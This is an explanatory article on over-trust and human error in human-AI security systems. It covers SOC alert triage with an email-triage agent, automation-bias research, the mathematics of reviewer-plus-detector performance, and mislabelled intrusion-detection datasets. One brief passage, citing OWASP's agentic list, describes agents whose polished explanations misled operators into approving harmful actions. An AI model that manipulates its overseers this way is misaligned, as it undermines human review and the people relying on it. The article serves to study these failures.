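# Human error and over-trust in combined human and AI security systems

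## Where people stand in an AI security system, and how they can fail

Many organisations now use both software and people to look for threats. An AI model examines emails, network events, X-ray images, camera footage or photographs of faces and gives a verdict, such as "malicious", "safe" or "match". Some people supply the model's training examples, its settings and the cases it has to judge. Others, the reviewers, confirm the verdict, reject it or act on it. The combined system can therefore fail without a clever attack, even when the model performs as well as its makers promised, if someone gives it a wrong input or accepts a wrong output.

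### One email, from inbox to stored lesson

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates signs of attack. Much of its work is alert triage, which is deciding whether an alert is a real threat, harmless, or in need of further investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on the subject and finds AI at every stage: filtering alerts, ranking them, joining related ones into a single incident, and helping the analyst interpret the result. For example, Microsoft sells an agent (an AI program that carries out a task of several steps by itself) that triages emails employees have reported as suspicious. Microsoft's documentation is detailed enough to follow a single message through the whole process.

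Suppose a fraudulent email gets past the mail filter and reaches someone in the accounts department. The AI agent starts only when the employee presses the report button in Outlook, which raises an alert. This report is the first thing the system needs from a person. If the employee deletes the message or believes it, and so doesn't report it, the agent doesn't start.

The agent works only if an administrator has already turned on monitoring of reported messages and the matching alert policy, given the agent permission to read email, and turned off a built-in rule that automatically closes these alerts. If the rule stays on, the agent skips the alerts because they are already closed.

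The agent then analyses the text of the email, opens its files and links in a safe environment, compares them with records of known threats and, as Microsoft describes it, gives a verdict with a written explanation. It closes the alert itself if it classifies the report as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as a real threat. Analysts therefore have to review only the emails judged malicious. By turning the agent on, the organisation in effect accepts in advance every verdict that an email is safe. An analyst who wants to check one of these verdicts has to find it, for instance by filtering the queue for the agent's tag.

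For an email that stays open, the analyst sees the verdict and the main incriminating evidence, and can call up the steps that led to the verdict. At this second point of acceptance, the analyst keeps or changes the classification, then acts, perhaps by deleting copies of the message from other inboxes or resetting an account.

In the last step, an analyst who changes a classification records why. By default the software only stores the reason for audit, but the analyst can also choose to teach the agent. The software then turns the comment into a "lesson", checks it against earlier feedback and shows a preview. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent uses it as evidence when similar emails arrive. This makes the reviewer a supplier again, and a mistaken lesson will affect cases this analyst never sees. The preview is itself an AI output that the analyst may accept too quickly. Ndichu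 and colleagues describe the same loop in general terms, in which analysts' feedback from any stage can be used in later filtering and in tuning the detection rules that raise alerts.

Other security systems have the same structure. At an airport, someone puts a bag on the belt, software marks a suspicious shape in the X-ray image, and a screener clears the bag or sends it for a search. In camera-based weapon detection, software flags a possible gun, a person confirms or dismisses the alert, and guards or police respond. In a police face search, a detective submits a photograph, software returns a ranked list of similar faces, and an examiner picks one or none. All three also depend on examples that people labelled and a threshold that someone chose. They differ from the email case mainly in how fast a mistake does harm. An analyst can reopen a closed email alert the next morning, but false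 face matches have led police to arrest innocent people, and a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland brought armed officers to a student.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss (false negative) | A real threat that the system judges safe | The agent closes a phishing email as harmless |
| False alarm (false positive) | A harmless case that the system judges a threat | Software flags an umbrella as a rifle |
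| Recall | The share of real threats that the system catches | Screeners stop 45 of 50 test knives, a recall of 90% |
| Base rate | The share of all cases that are real threats | One reported email in ten is phishing, a base rate of 10% |
| Over-trust | Accepting an AI's output more readily than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant | An analyst passes every "safe" verdict from a tool that misses one threat in five |
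| Under-trust | Rejecting or ignoring an AI's output more readily than its accuracy and the other evidence warrant | After forty false gun alerts, a guard dismisses the next without looking at the picture |
| Automation bias | The tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own checking | A detective sticks to the top face match although the man has an alibi |
| Omission error | Failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it | A screener passes a visible knife because the software drew no box around it |
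| Commission error | Acting on a wrong output because the system gave it | An analyst locks a colleague's account over a harmless email marked "malicious" |

The base rate of real attacks depends on what is counted. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* gives Microsoft's figure that 90 percent of the emails employees report as phishing are harmless, which means a base rate of about 10 percent. The rate can be far lower for alerts of all kinds. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a real attack. A reviewer there who called every alert harmless would be right nearly every time. They calculate the false positive rate as a share of the harmless cases only, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. At one attack per 10,000 alerts, a detector with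 a false positive rate of 1 percent raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

It is also possible that nobody ever decides on an alert, which is neither a miss nor a false alarm in the usual sense. Ndichu and colleagues report these alerts separately, as the uninvestigated rate.

Whether someone over-trusts or under-trusts a tool depends on how reliable the tool is. Accepting a "safe" verdict without checking it is sensible if the tool is rarely wrong, but reckless if it often is. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a military example of each error. With the US Army's Patriot missile system, people followed incorrect directions from the automation. With the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, a bias against the automation led to harm.

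### Where the ideas come from

Most of this vocabulary is older than current AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of automation* (1983), argued that automating a process leaves the operator with the jobs people do worst, watching for rare faults and taking over suddenly, while the skills needed to take over fade from lack of use. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites Bainbridge in arguing that a human "in the loop" does not by itself rescue a system. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) supplied the terms "misuse", for over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", for neglect of it. False alarms are a frequent cause of disuse, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in summarising this work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran an often-cited comparison in which student volunteers did a simulated flight task with or without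 an automated aid. Aviation Today (2000) reports that there were 80 students and that half had the aid. It monitored the system and recommended decisions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments did better.

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people with and without an aid on the same events. It finds that the aid still modestly improved performance where it made no error, and that the damage came where it was wrong. Whether a team is better off with such an aid therefore depends on how often the aid errs and how much harm those errors do. The study tested students on a basic simulator, so its results cannot settle that question for a SOC.

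Automation bias differs from complacency, which means monitoring too little. A complacent analyst never opens the alerts that the agent closed, while an analyst with automation bias may open one, notice that the sender's address does not belong to the bank, and still accept the agent's "safe" label. Writers often don't separate the two. Kahn and colleagues include reduced vigilance in their account of automation bias, and Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, treat both as risks that grow as SOCs automate. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* separates them because people without the aid did not make the same omissions, so a general tendency to complacency cannot be the explanation. But that does not obviously rule out people becoming careless once they have an aid, which is what most of us would call complacency about automation.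 The distinction is still useful in practice, because ordering an analyst to open more closed alerts treats complacency but does little for someone who discounts what the alerts contain.

Alberdi et al. (2009) go further and object to words like "over-reliance". Such words suggest that the cause is too much faith in the machine, so managers turn to training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of the behaviour. Their case comes from health care, but it also applies to security. An analyst with little faith in a tool may still accept its wrong verdict because sixty more alerts are waiting. Over-trust, as the table defines it, is best read as a description of what a reviewer accepts, without assuming a reason.

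### What the evidence says now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The report gives no overall rate. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

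The most telling study they cite is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The effect of extra effort is a concern for anyone designing a review screen. In the email example, leaving the agent's classification alone takes no effort, while changing it means choosing a new one from a menu and writing a reason.

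Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is only one study, but the result is roughly what Bainbridge would have predicted. Proposed remedies include making people more accountable for decisions, prompting slow and deliberate thinking, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff rely too much on an AI, but they caution that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the setting.

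They name aviation, task monitoring, medicine, annotation and writing as settings for automation bias, so applying their conclusion to security is an extrapolation, though probably a sound one. SOC research does not yet fill this gap, because Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of their 87 core studies drew on production or field evidence.

### In what sense this is a new vulnerability

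Older security writing often discusses people, but mostly as targets. An attacker tricks an employee into opening a file or giving away a password, and the employee is not part of the detector that should have caught the attack. In the email example, both the employee and the analyst are part of the detector. The employee's report works as a sensor, and the analyst's correction changes how the agent classifies later mail. An honest mistake by either has the same effect as a faulty component, and testing the model alone will not find it.

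Screeners and radar operators worked with machine alarms long before language models existed. Kahn and colleagues point to the UK Post Office, where people accepted a faulty accounting system's figures against substantial evidence, leading to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. That system contained no AI. Current AI adds a fluent explanation to its verdict, which can persuade a reviewer in a way that an older alarm's light or tone did not. The reviewer's answer can now also go back into the system and shape later verdicts.

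The risk lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, show that security practitioners recognise over-trust as a risk, though the wording has changed. In the first list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), *LLM09: Overreliance* was a separate entry about people or systems depending on a model without enough oversight. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* reduced overreliance to a "related issue" within a wider entry and described it as users placing "excessive trust" in a model's output. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. Misinformation has risen from ninth place to seventh, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* it now covers wrong or unsupported output credible enough to influence an automated workflow or an agent's action as well as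 a human decision.

Misinformation rose because, for this edition, OWASP checked its members' votes against 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners voted Misinformation near the bottom while the incidents put it near the top, the widest gap on the list. Seventh place is a compromise between the two rankings, with the votes carrying three-quarters of the weight.

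In OWASP's separate list for agents, misplaced trust does have its own heading, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, uses the word "over-trust" and describes an attacker who exploits it to obtain an unsafe or fraudulent approval.

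An attack can also succeed without the attacker tampering with the AI. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which explicitly calls overreliance a vulnerability, gives the example of a person who asks a chatbot about a suspicious email, is told that it looks safe, and clicks the link. That person has no reason to press the report button, so the SOC's own agent never receives the email.

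## How a person's errors and a model's errors combine

An organisation that adds a reviewer to an AI detector usually hopes to catch threats the detector misses. Three numbers decide whether it will. Let r be the share of threats the AI flags, h1 the chance that the reviewer confirms a threat the AI flagged, and h0 the chance that the reviewer catches a threat the AI cleared. The pair catches a threat either when the AI flags it and the reviewer agrees, or when the AI clears it and the reviewer objects. Adding the two gives:

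recall of the pair = r × h1 + (1 − r) × h0

Harmless cases follow the same pattern. Let f be the share of harmless cases the AI flags, g1 the chance that the reviewer confirms one of these false alarms, and g0 the chance that the reviewer raises an alarm over a harmless case the AI cleared. Then:

false alarm rate of the pair = f × g1 + (1 − f) × g0

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe this model in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* and credit it to Robinson and Sorkin (1985). It assumes that the AI judges first and the reviewer makes the final decision.

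### How adding a reviewer can lower recall

Suppose the AI flags 90% of threats, and a reviewer working alone would catch 80% of both the threats the AI flags and those it misses. A flag makes the reviewer look harder, so they confirm 95% of flagged threats. If they examine cleared cases as carefully as they would without the AI, h0 (the share of missed threats they catch) stays at 0.80, and the pair's recall is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.935, which is better than either alone. But if a "safe" verdict makes the reviewer less willing to object and h0 falls to 0.30, recall drops to 0.885, and the organisation would catch more threats by acting on the AI's verdicts without human review.

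Deference is only part of the cause. A reviewer who accepted every verdict would have an h1 of 1 and an h0 of 0, and the pair's recall would equal the AI's 0.90. This pair does worse because the reviewer trusts the AI's clearances but rejects 5% of its correct flags. To break even, the reviewer has to catch as many threats among the cleared cases as they lose among the flagged ones, which here means an h0 of 0.45. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer missed threats to find. If r were 0.95, h0 would also have to be 0.95. If r were 0.98, a reviewer who rejected 5% of correct flags would lower recall even if they caught every threat the AI missed.

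In exchange, the reviewer reduces false alarms. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are threats. The AI flags 10% of harmless cases, and the reviewer confirms 20% of those false alarms. A careful reviewer also raises an alarm over 2% of the harmless cases the AI cleared, while one who defers to the AI almost never does. All these rates are invented for illustration.

| Who decides | Threats caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 9,000 harmless cases |
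|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 900 |
| AI and a reviewer who checks cleared cases carefully (h0 = 0.80) | 935 | 342 |
| AI and a reviewer who defers to "safe" verdicts (h0 = 0.30) | 885 | about 180 |
| AI and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases (h0 = 0) | 855 | 180 |

Compared with the AI alone, the deferring reviewer misses 15 more threats but removes about 720 false alarms, or 48 for each additional threat missed. That may be worthwhile if every false alarm sends armed police to a school, but not if a single missed intrusion could shut down a hospital. The careful reviewer has the highest recall, but has to look through 8,200 cleared cases to find 80 threats.

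*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models a SOC where analysts see only the events that the system flags, as in the last row of the table. Detectors on the network, individual computers and industrial equipment together catch 98.4% of attacks and flag 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a random share of the alerts, and the system acts on the rest automatically. As the reviewed share rises from 12% to 100%, the false alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate falls from 97.1% to 88.5%.

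These figures come from a model, and nobody has checked them against a working SOC. They assume that analysts confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. Full review lowers detection because it multiplies the detection rate of 0.984 by 0.90. An analyst who never sees cleared cases can't catch the attacks among them, so review can only lower recall. At the model's base rate of 2%, full review loses about 17 attacks in every 10,000 events and removes nearly 1,200 false alarms.

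In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, detection and false alarms both fall in a straight line as review increases. For any fixed costs of misses, false alarms and analysts' time, the best amount of review is therefore either none or as much as the staff can manage, so the equations don't support the paper's conclusion that the best amount lies somewhere between none and all. An intermediate amount could still be best because of something the model leaves out, for example if analysts tire as the queue grows, or if they review the doubtful alerts and leave the clear-cut ones to the system.

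### Why independence matters

The threats the AI misses are often harder for the reviewer too, although the worked example assumed they were not. For example, a fake invoice sent from a real supplier's hijacked account gives few clues to either the software or the analyst. Suppose the reviewer alone still catches 80% of all threats, but only half of those the AI misses. Even if the reviewer never defers to the AI, the pair's recall is then 0.905, hardly better than the AI's. Adding a second reviewer also helps little if both people miss the same cases.

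Shared blind spots and deference both lower h0, but they need different remedies. Hiding the AI's verdict would stop the reviewer from deferring to it, but would not help them with threats that neither can see. A team can separate the two causes by measuring h0 with the verdict hidden and with it shown.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) comes close to making that comparison. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer from an AI. Without AI help, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, because items that are hard for Sonnet also tend to be hard for people. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell further, to 20.6%. With a different kind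 of help from Google's Gemini, the corresponding fall was from 36.2% to 21.8%. People became more accurate on the items the models got right, so an overall average would largely have hidden the loss.

This comparison was not randomised, so the help may not have caused all of the fall. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that models find difficult, so a security tool in daily use should perform better. Their results still favour pairing a model with a person rather than with a second model, because people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's correlated with each other at 0.60, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

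Telling a model to think differently from people does not reliably make its errors more independent of theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that language models' errors correlate with people's on two sets of prediction tasks. The researchers tried prompts that asked the model to correct for human mistakes, argue the contrary case or use different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation, where the model tends to err in the opposite direction from people.

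A person and an AI may also draw on the same evidence without the person noticing. An AI might flag an email because the sender's web domain is a week old. The analyst then notices the new domain and takes it as confirmation, counting one fact twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people who make this mistake. In the model, people still gain from the AI's advice if the overlap in evidence is small. With a moderate overlap, only a strong AI helps, and a weak one makes their decisions worse. With a large overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

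### How an ideal reviewer would weigh a verdict

Signal detection theory describes how anyone, human or machine, tells threats from harmless cases when the evidence is uncertain. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Threats look more suspicious on average, but some harmless cases look worse than some threats. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer calls a case a threat. Under the usual assumption that impressions follow two bell curves of equal width:

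d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% has a sensitivity of about 1.7. A reviewer with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 34% has about the same sensitivity, and catches more threats only because of a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms, while greater sensitivity can increase recall and reduce false alarms together.

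An ideal reviewer adjusts their threshold for calling a case a threat according to the AI's verdict. In Robinson and Sorkin's model, the reviewer starts from p, the chance that a case with this verdict is a threat, and should call it a threat only if their own evidence favours a threat by more than (1 − p)/p to 1. In the table's example, half of the 1,800 flagged cases are threats, so any evidence that leans towards a threat is enough. Only 100 of the 8,200 cleared cases are threats, so the evidence has to favour a threat by more than 81 to 1. These thresholds assume that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold for cleared cases falls to about 4 to 1.

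This is an application of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a threat by how many times likelier the evidence is if the case is a threat than if it is harmless. Suppose an analyst opens an email the AI has cleared and finds a type of sender address that is 20 times as common in phishing as in harmless mail. The odds of phishing rise from 1:81 to 20:81, a probability of about 20%. The email is still probably harmless, so an analyst who keeps the "safe" label may be reasoning correctly, but a one-in-five chance of phishing would surely justify another minute of checking. The probability would be lower if the AI had already taken the address into account.

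A high rate of agreement with the AI therefore doesn't prove over-trust. Among the 8,200 cleared cases, the careful reviewer misses 20 threats and raises 162 false alarms, while the deferring reviewer misses 70 and raises almost no false alarms, making fewer than half as many mistakes in total. The careful reviewer does better only if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. In security it usually is, but an agreement rate doesn't measure those costs, the base rate or the AI's accuracy.

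An analyst needs to know how often a tool is right to decide how much weight to give its verdict. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) lists four success factors for automating a SOC, which include appraising the automation's performance and training analysts on it.

### Compliance and reliance

A reviewer can respond differently to an AI's alarms and to its silence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) uses "compliance" for acting when the system raises an alarm and "reliance" for holding back when it doesn't. In the formulas, more compliance raises h1 and g1, and more reliance lowers h0 and g0. The deferring reviewer in the worked example relies heavily on silence but does not comply with every alarm, and a single "trust" score would hide that difference. Both terms describe only behaviour,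 and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that they imply no particular psychological cause.

The distinction grew out of an experiment in Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students did a task like controlling a production plant, with a warning light that was informative for some of them and not for others. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

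Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured compliance and reliance as shifts in the decision threshold. Eighty students sorted products into intact and faulty ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. Alone, their average sensitivity was 1.8. Half of them then worked with a better aid, which had a sensitivity of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time. Ideally, they would have lowered their threshold by about 1.2 after an alarm and raised it by the same amount after an all-clear. Those who got no feedback on their decisions shifted it by only 0.8 and 0.6, and reached a joint sensitivity of 2.0. Those who got feedback shifted it by 1.1 and 1.2 and reached 2.5, still slightly below the aid's 2.6.

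The other students had an aid with a sensitivity of only 1.05. They still followed it to some extent, and their sensitivity fell to 1.6, whether or not they got feedback. Students relied too little on the good aid and too much on the poor one. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to follow an aid when they trusted it more than themselves, but self-confidence did not predict how much students used the aid. The two researchers suspect people see the aid as a teammate, and so feel they should take some of its advice but also contribute something themselves.

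### How well pairs perform in experiments

People often underuse accurate aids. In Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots, helped by an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. The aid improved their judgements, but in two of the experiments they would have done clearly better by copying its answer every time. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people, found that they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which the aid could have helped them most.

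The pattern also appears in security tasks. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People aided by a face recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found that people used an aid less well than they could have. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that an aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, who were much better to begin with, although the difference in the aid's effect between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

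None of this rules out over-trust in real workplaces. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's task were faulty, and the students had nothing else to do. An analyst who faces rare threats and a long queue has more reason to accept a "safe" verdict, and may never learn if it was wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

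The second result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team ran the same design on several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

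Most security verdicts are choices between fixed options, and on such tasks people and AI together did worse than the better partner alone, by an average of 0.27. Applying that figure to a SOC is risky because results varied greatly between experiments, and many studies measured only overall accuracy, which weights a missed attack and a false alarm equally. Vaccaro and colleagues say that keeping people in the process may be worthwhile even where the AI is more accurate, if those people prevent rare but very damaging errors.

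Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. This looks like a larger loss than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory.

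Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the final decision always follows a verdict they share, the person must be right in more than half of the disagreements where the decision sides with them, and the same holds for the AI. The pair was more accurate than both members in only three of seven clinical datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

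Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their counts suggest almost the opposite, that clinicians tended to hold on to their own answers. In a study of knee scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times. They kept their own answer in 440 of those cases and were wrong in 238 of them. Clinicians in the other three unsuccessful studies also kept their own answer in most disagreements. They had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

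A SOC could run the same check on its own records by counting how often analysts who overruled the AI turned out to be right. It should count overruled "safe" verdicts separately from dismissed alarms. Overruling a "safe" verdict can be worthwhile even if the analyst is usually wrong, because catching one attack may justify many wasted investigations, but dismissing alarms is worthwhile only if the analyst is right much more often.

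## Wrong labels, feedback and settings given to detection models

A detector's recall and false alarm rate depend heavily on the work people do before it is used. They label its training examples, their decisions on old alerts become further examples, and they choose its settings. One mistake in this work can affect thousands of later cases, and an analyst looking at a single alert is unlikely to notice it.

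### Labels in training data

To train a detector, someone supplies past cases and labels each one as an attack or harmless. The training software adjusts the model until its verdicts match these labels as closely as possible, so the model also learns any pattern in the labelling mistakes. Researchers usually test the model on other cases from the same collection, labelled in the same way. A model can therefore learn a mistake from wrong labels and have that mistake scored as correct in testing.

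Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed inaccurate labels among ten common pitfalls. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in each. Reliable labels for attacks and malware are hard to get, so researchers often rely on services such as VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs and is not always consistent.

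The best-documented case is CICIDS2017, a dataset of traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded on a test network over five days. It holds about 2.8 million flows, each a summary of one connection between two computers. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still lists it among the most used benchmarks for network intrusion detection. The dataset's creators ran the attacks themselves, so they knew which machines were involved and when. They labelled every flow between an attacking machine and a victim during those times as an attack, without checking what it contained.

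In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined the raw traffic and found that many of these flows contained no attack. For example, infected machines tried to contact the server that controlled them, but two in three attempts failed. Of 1,507 flows labelled as password guessing on a website, only 151 kept the label after the corrections. The software that built the flows also wrongly cut off the end of many connections and recorded it as a new flow. These fragments made up a quarter of the dataset. In all, the researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic.

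They then trained the same type of model on the original and the corrected data. Its recall for botnet traffic (messages between infected machines and their controller) rose from 45% to 99%. With the original labels, the model had learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic. The difference did not show in overall accuracy, which was 99% both times, because fewer than one flow in a thousand was botnet traffic.

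Part of the improvement came from an easier test. Engelen and colleagues relabelled the failed connections as "attempted" and counted them as harmless when they scored the model. They argue that a detector that examines each flow separately can't tell whether a failed connection belongs to an attack. That is reasonable for this type of detector, but the correct label depends partly on what the detector is for, since an analyst would still want to know that an infected computer is trying to reach its controller.

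Later audits found more errors. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes mislabeled attacks, and *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports many further errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. According to *SoK* (2026), correcting CICIDS2017 changes which detectors rank best. Cleaning also shows that some scores rest on little evidence. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected data, which left only 104 web attacks, 32 of them for testing. With so few, missing one lowers recall by about 3 percentage points.

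Correcting labels can also lower a model's measured score. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) tested models that look for security flaws in program code. When people corrected the labels by hand, the models' precision (the share of their alarms that are right) fell by 29%, 50% and 80% on three datasets. Much of the code labelled as vulnerable was harmless, and the models had learned to flag similar code. Programmers using these models would have had to inspect a lot of sound code.

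The newest audits focus on detectors that watch activity inside computers. These detectors track which program started another, opened a file or contacted an address, and look for unusual links. Researchers often test them on data from exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) scored the same alarms from one such detector, MAGIC, against two published sets of labels for the same data. Its precision was 94% with the set that marks 12,852 items as malicious and below 0.1% with the set that marks 46.

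Moon and colleagues do not claim to know which set is right, and the shorter list isn't necessarily better. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) found that the same team's labels for other DARPA data left out several attacks described in the official reports, including a phishing email attack.

In *A New Hope for DARPA OpTC* (2025), Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud relabelled the records of three attacks on a network of about 1,000 computers. On one computer, a detector called Flash had 14% precision and 85% recall under the labels its developers had used, but 99% precision and 25% recall under the new labels. A SOC relying on the old figures would try to reduce false alarms, when the new figures would have made it worry about missed attacks.

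The new labels are probably more accurate, because two other researchers had published labels that gave Flash almost the same scores. But the two sets of labels gave different results for another detector on another computer, where precision was 46% with the other researchers' labels and 14% with those of Majorczyk and colleagues.

For some of the older labels for this network, researchers who study how attackers move between computers had marked all traffic leaving a compromised computer as malicious, a shortcut much like the one in CICIDS2017. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) counts about 25,000 malicious flows under that rule, but only 563 when labels are based on the malicious programs themselves. The second method misses some malicious flows, so the true number lies in between.

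In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several detectors with audited labels and with thresholds fixed before the test. They compared the detectors with a simple list of the program names and file locations seen during training. On four datasets, the list matched or beat the trained models on key measures. An organisation that chooses a detector by its published scores may therefore pay for complexity it doesn't need.

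### Analysts' verdicts as feedback

Once a detector is in use, its reviewers' decisions can supply new labels at little cost. *REFINE* (2026), an alert triage system, takes its labels from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts. The developers of such a system treat a closed case as correctly resolved. But if the analyst closed it because the AI called it safe, the stored label repeats the AI's classification while being recorded as the analyst's judgment.

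Suppose a model faces 1,000 threats and misses 100. Reviewers check all 100 "safe" verdicts, correct half and accept the rest. The system then stores 50 threats as "safe", all of a kind the model already gets wrong. The table compares these 50 wrong labels with 50 that are wrong by chance, for instance because analysts clicked the wrong button.

| Kind of threat | Number | Stored as "safe" if errors are random | Stored as "safe" if reviewers accept half of the misses |
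|---|---|---|---|
| Threats the model catches | 900 | 45 (5%) | 0 |
| Threats the model misses | 100 | 5 (5%) | 50 (50%) |

A model can overcome random labeling errors fairly easily, because 95% of the labels for every kind of threat are still right. When reviewers accept the model's misses, half the labels are wrong for the threats where the model most needs correcting. After retraining, the model will probably flag fewer of these threats, so reviewers will see more wrong "safe" verdicts and accept some of them too.

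Accepted misses also make the model's measured recall higher than its true recall. A model that catches 900 of 1,000 threats has a true recall of 90%. If reviewers accept 50 of the 100 misses, the stored labels include only 950 threats, and measured recall is 900 of 950, or about 95%. Measured recall rises as reviewers defer to the model more, and would be about 99% if they accepted 90 of the misses. Random errors don't have this effect. If 50 of the 1,000 threats were mislabeled at random, the model would be expected to catch 855 of the 950 known threats, which is still 90%.

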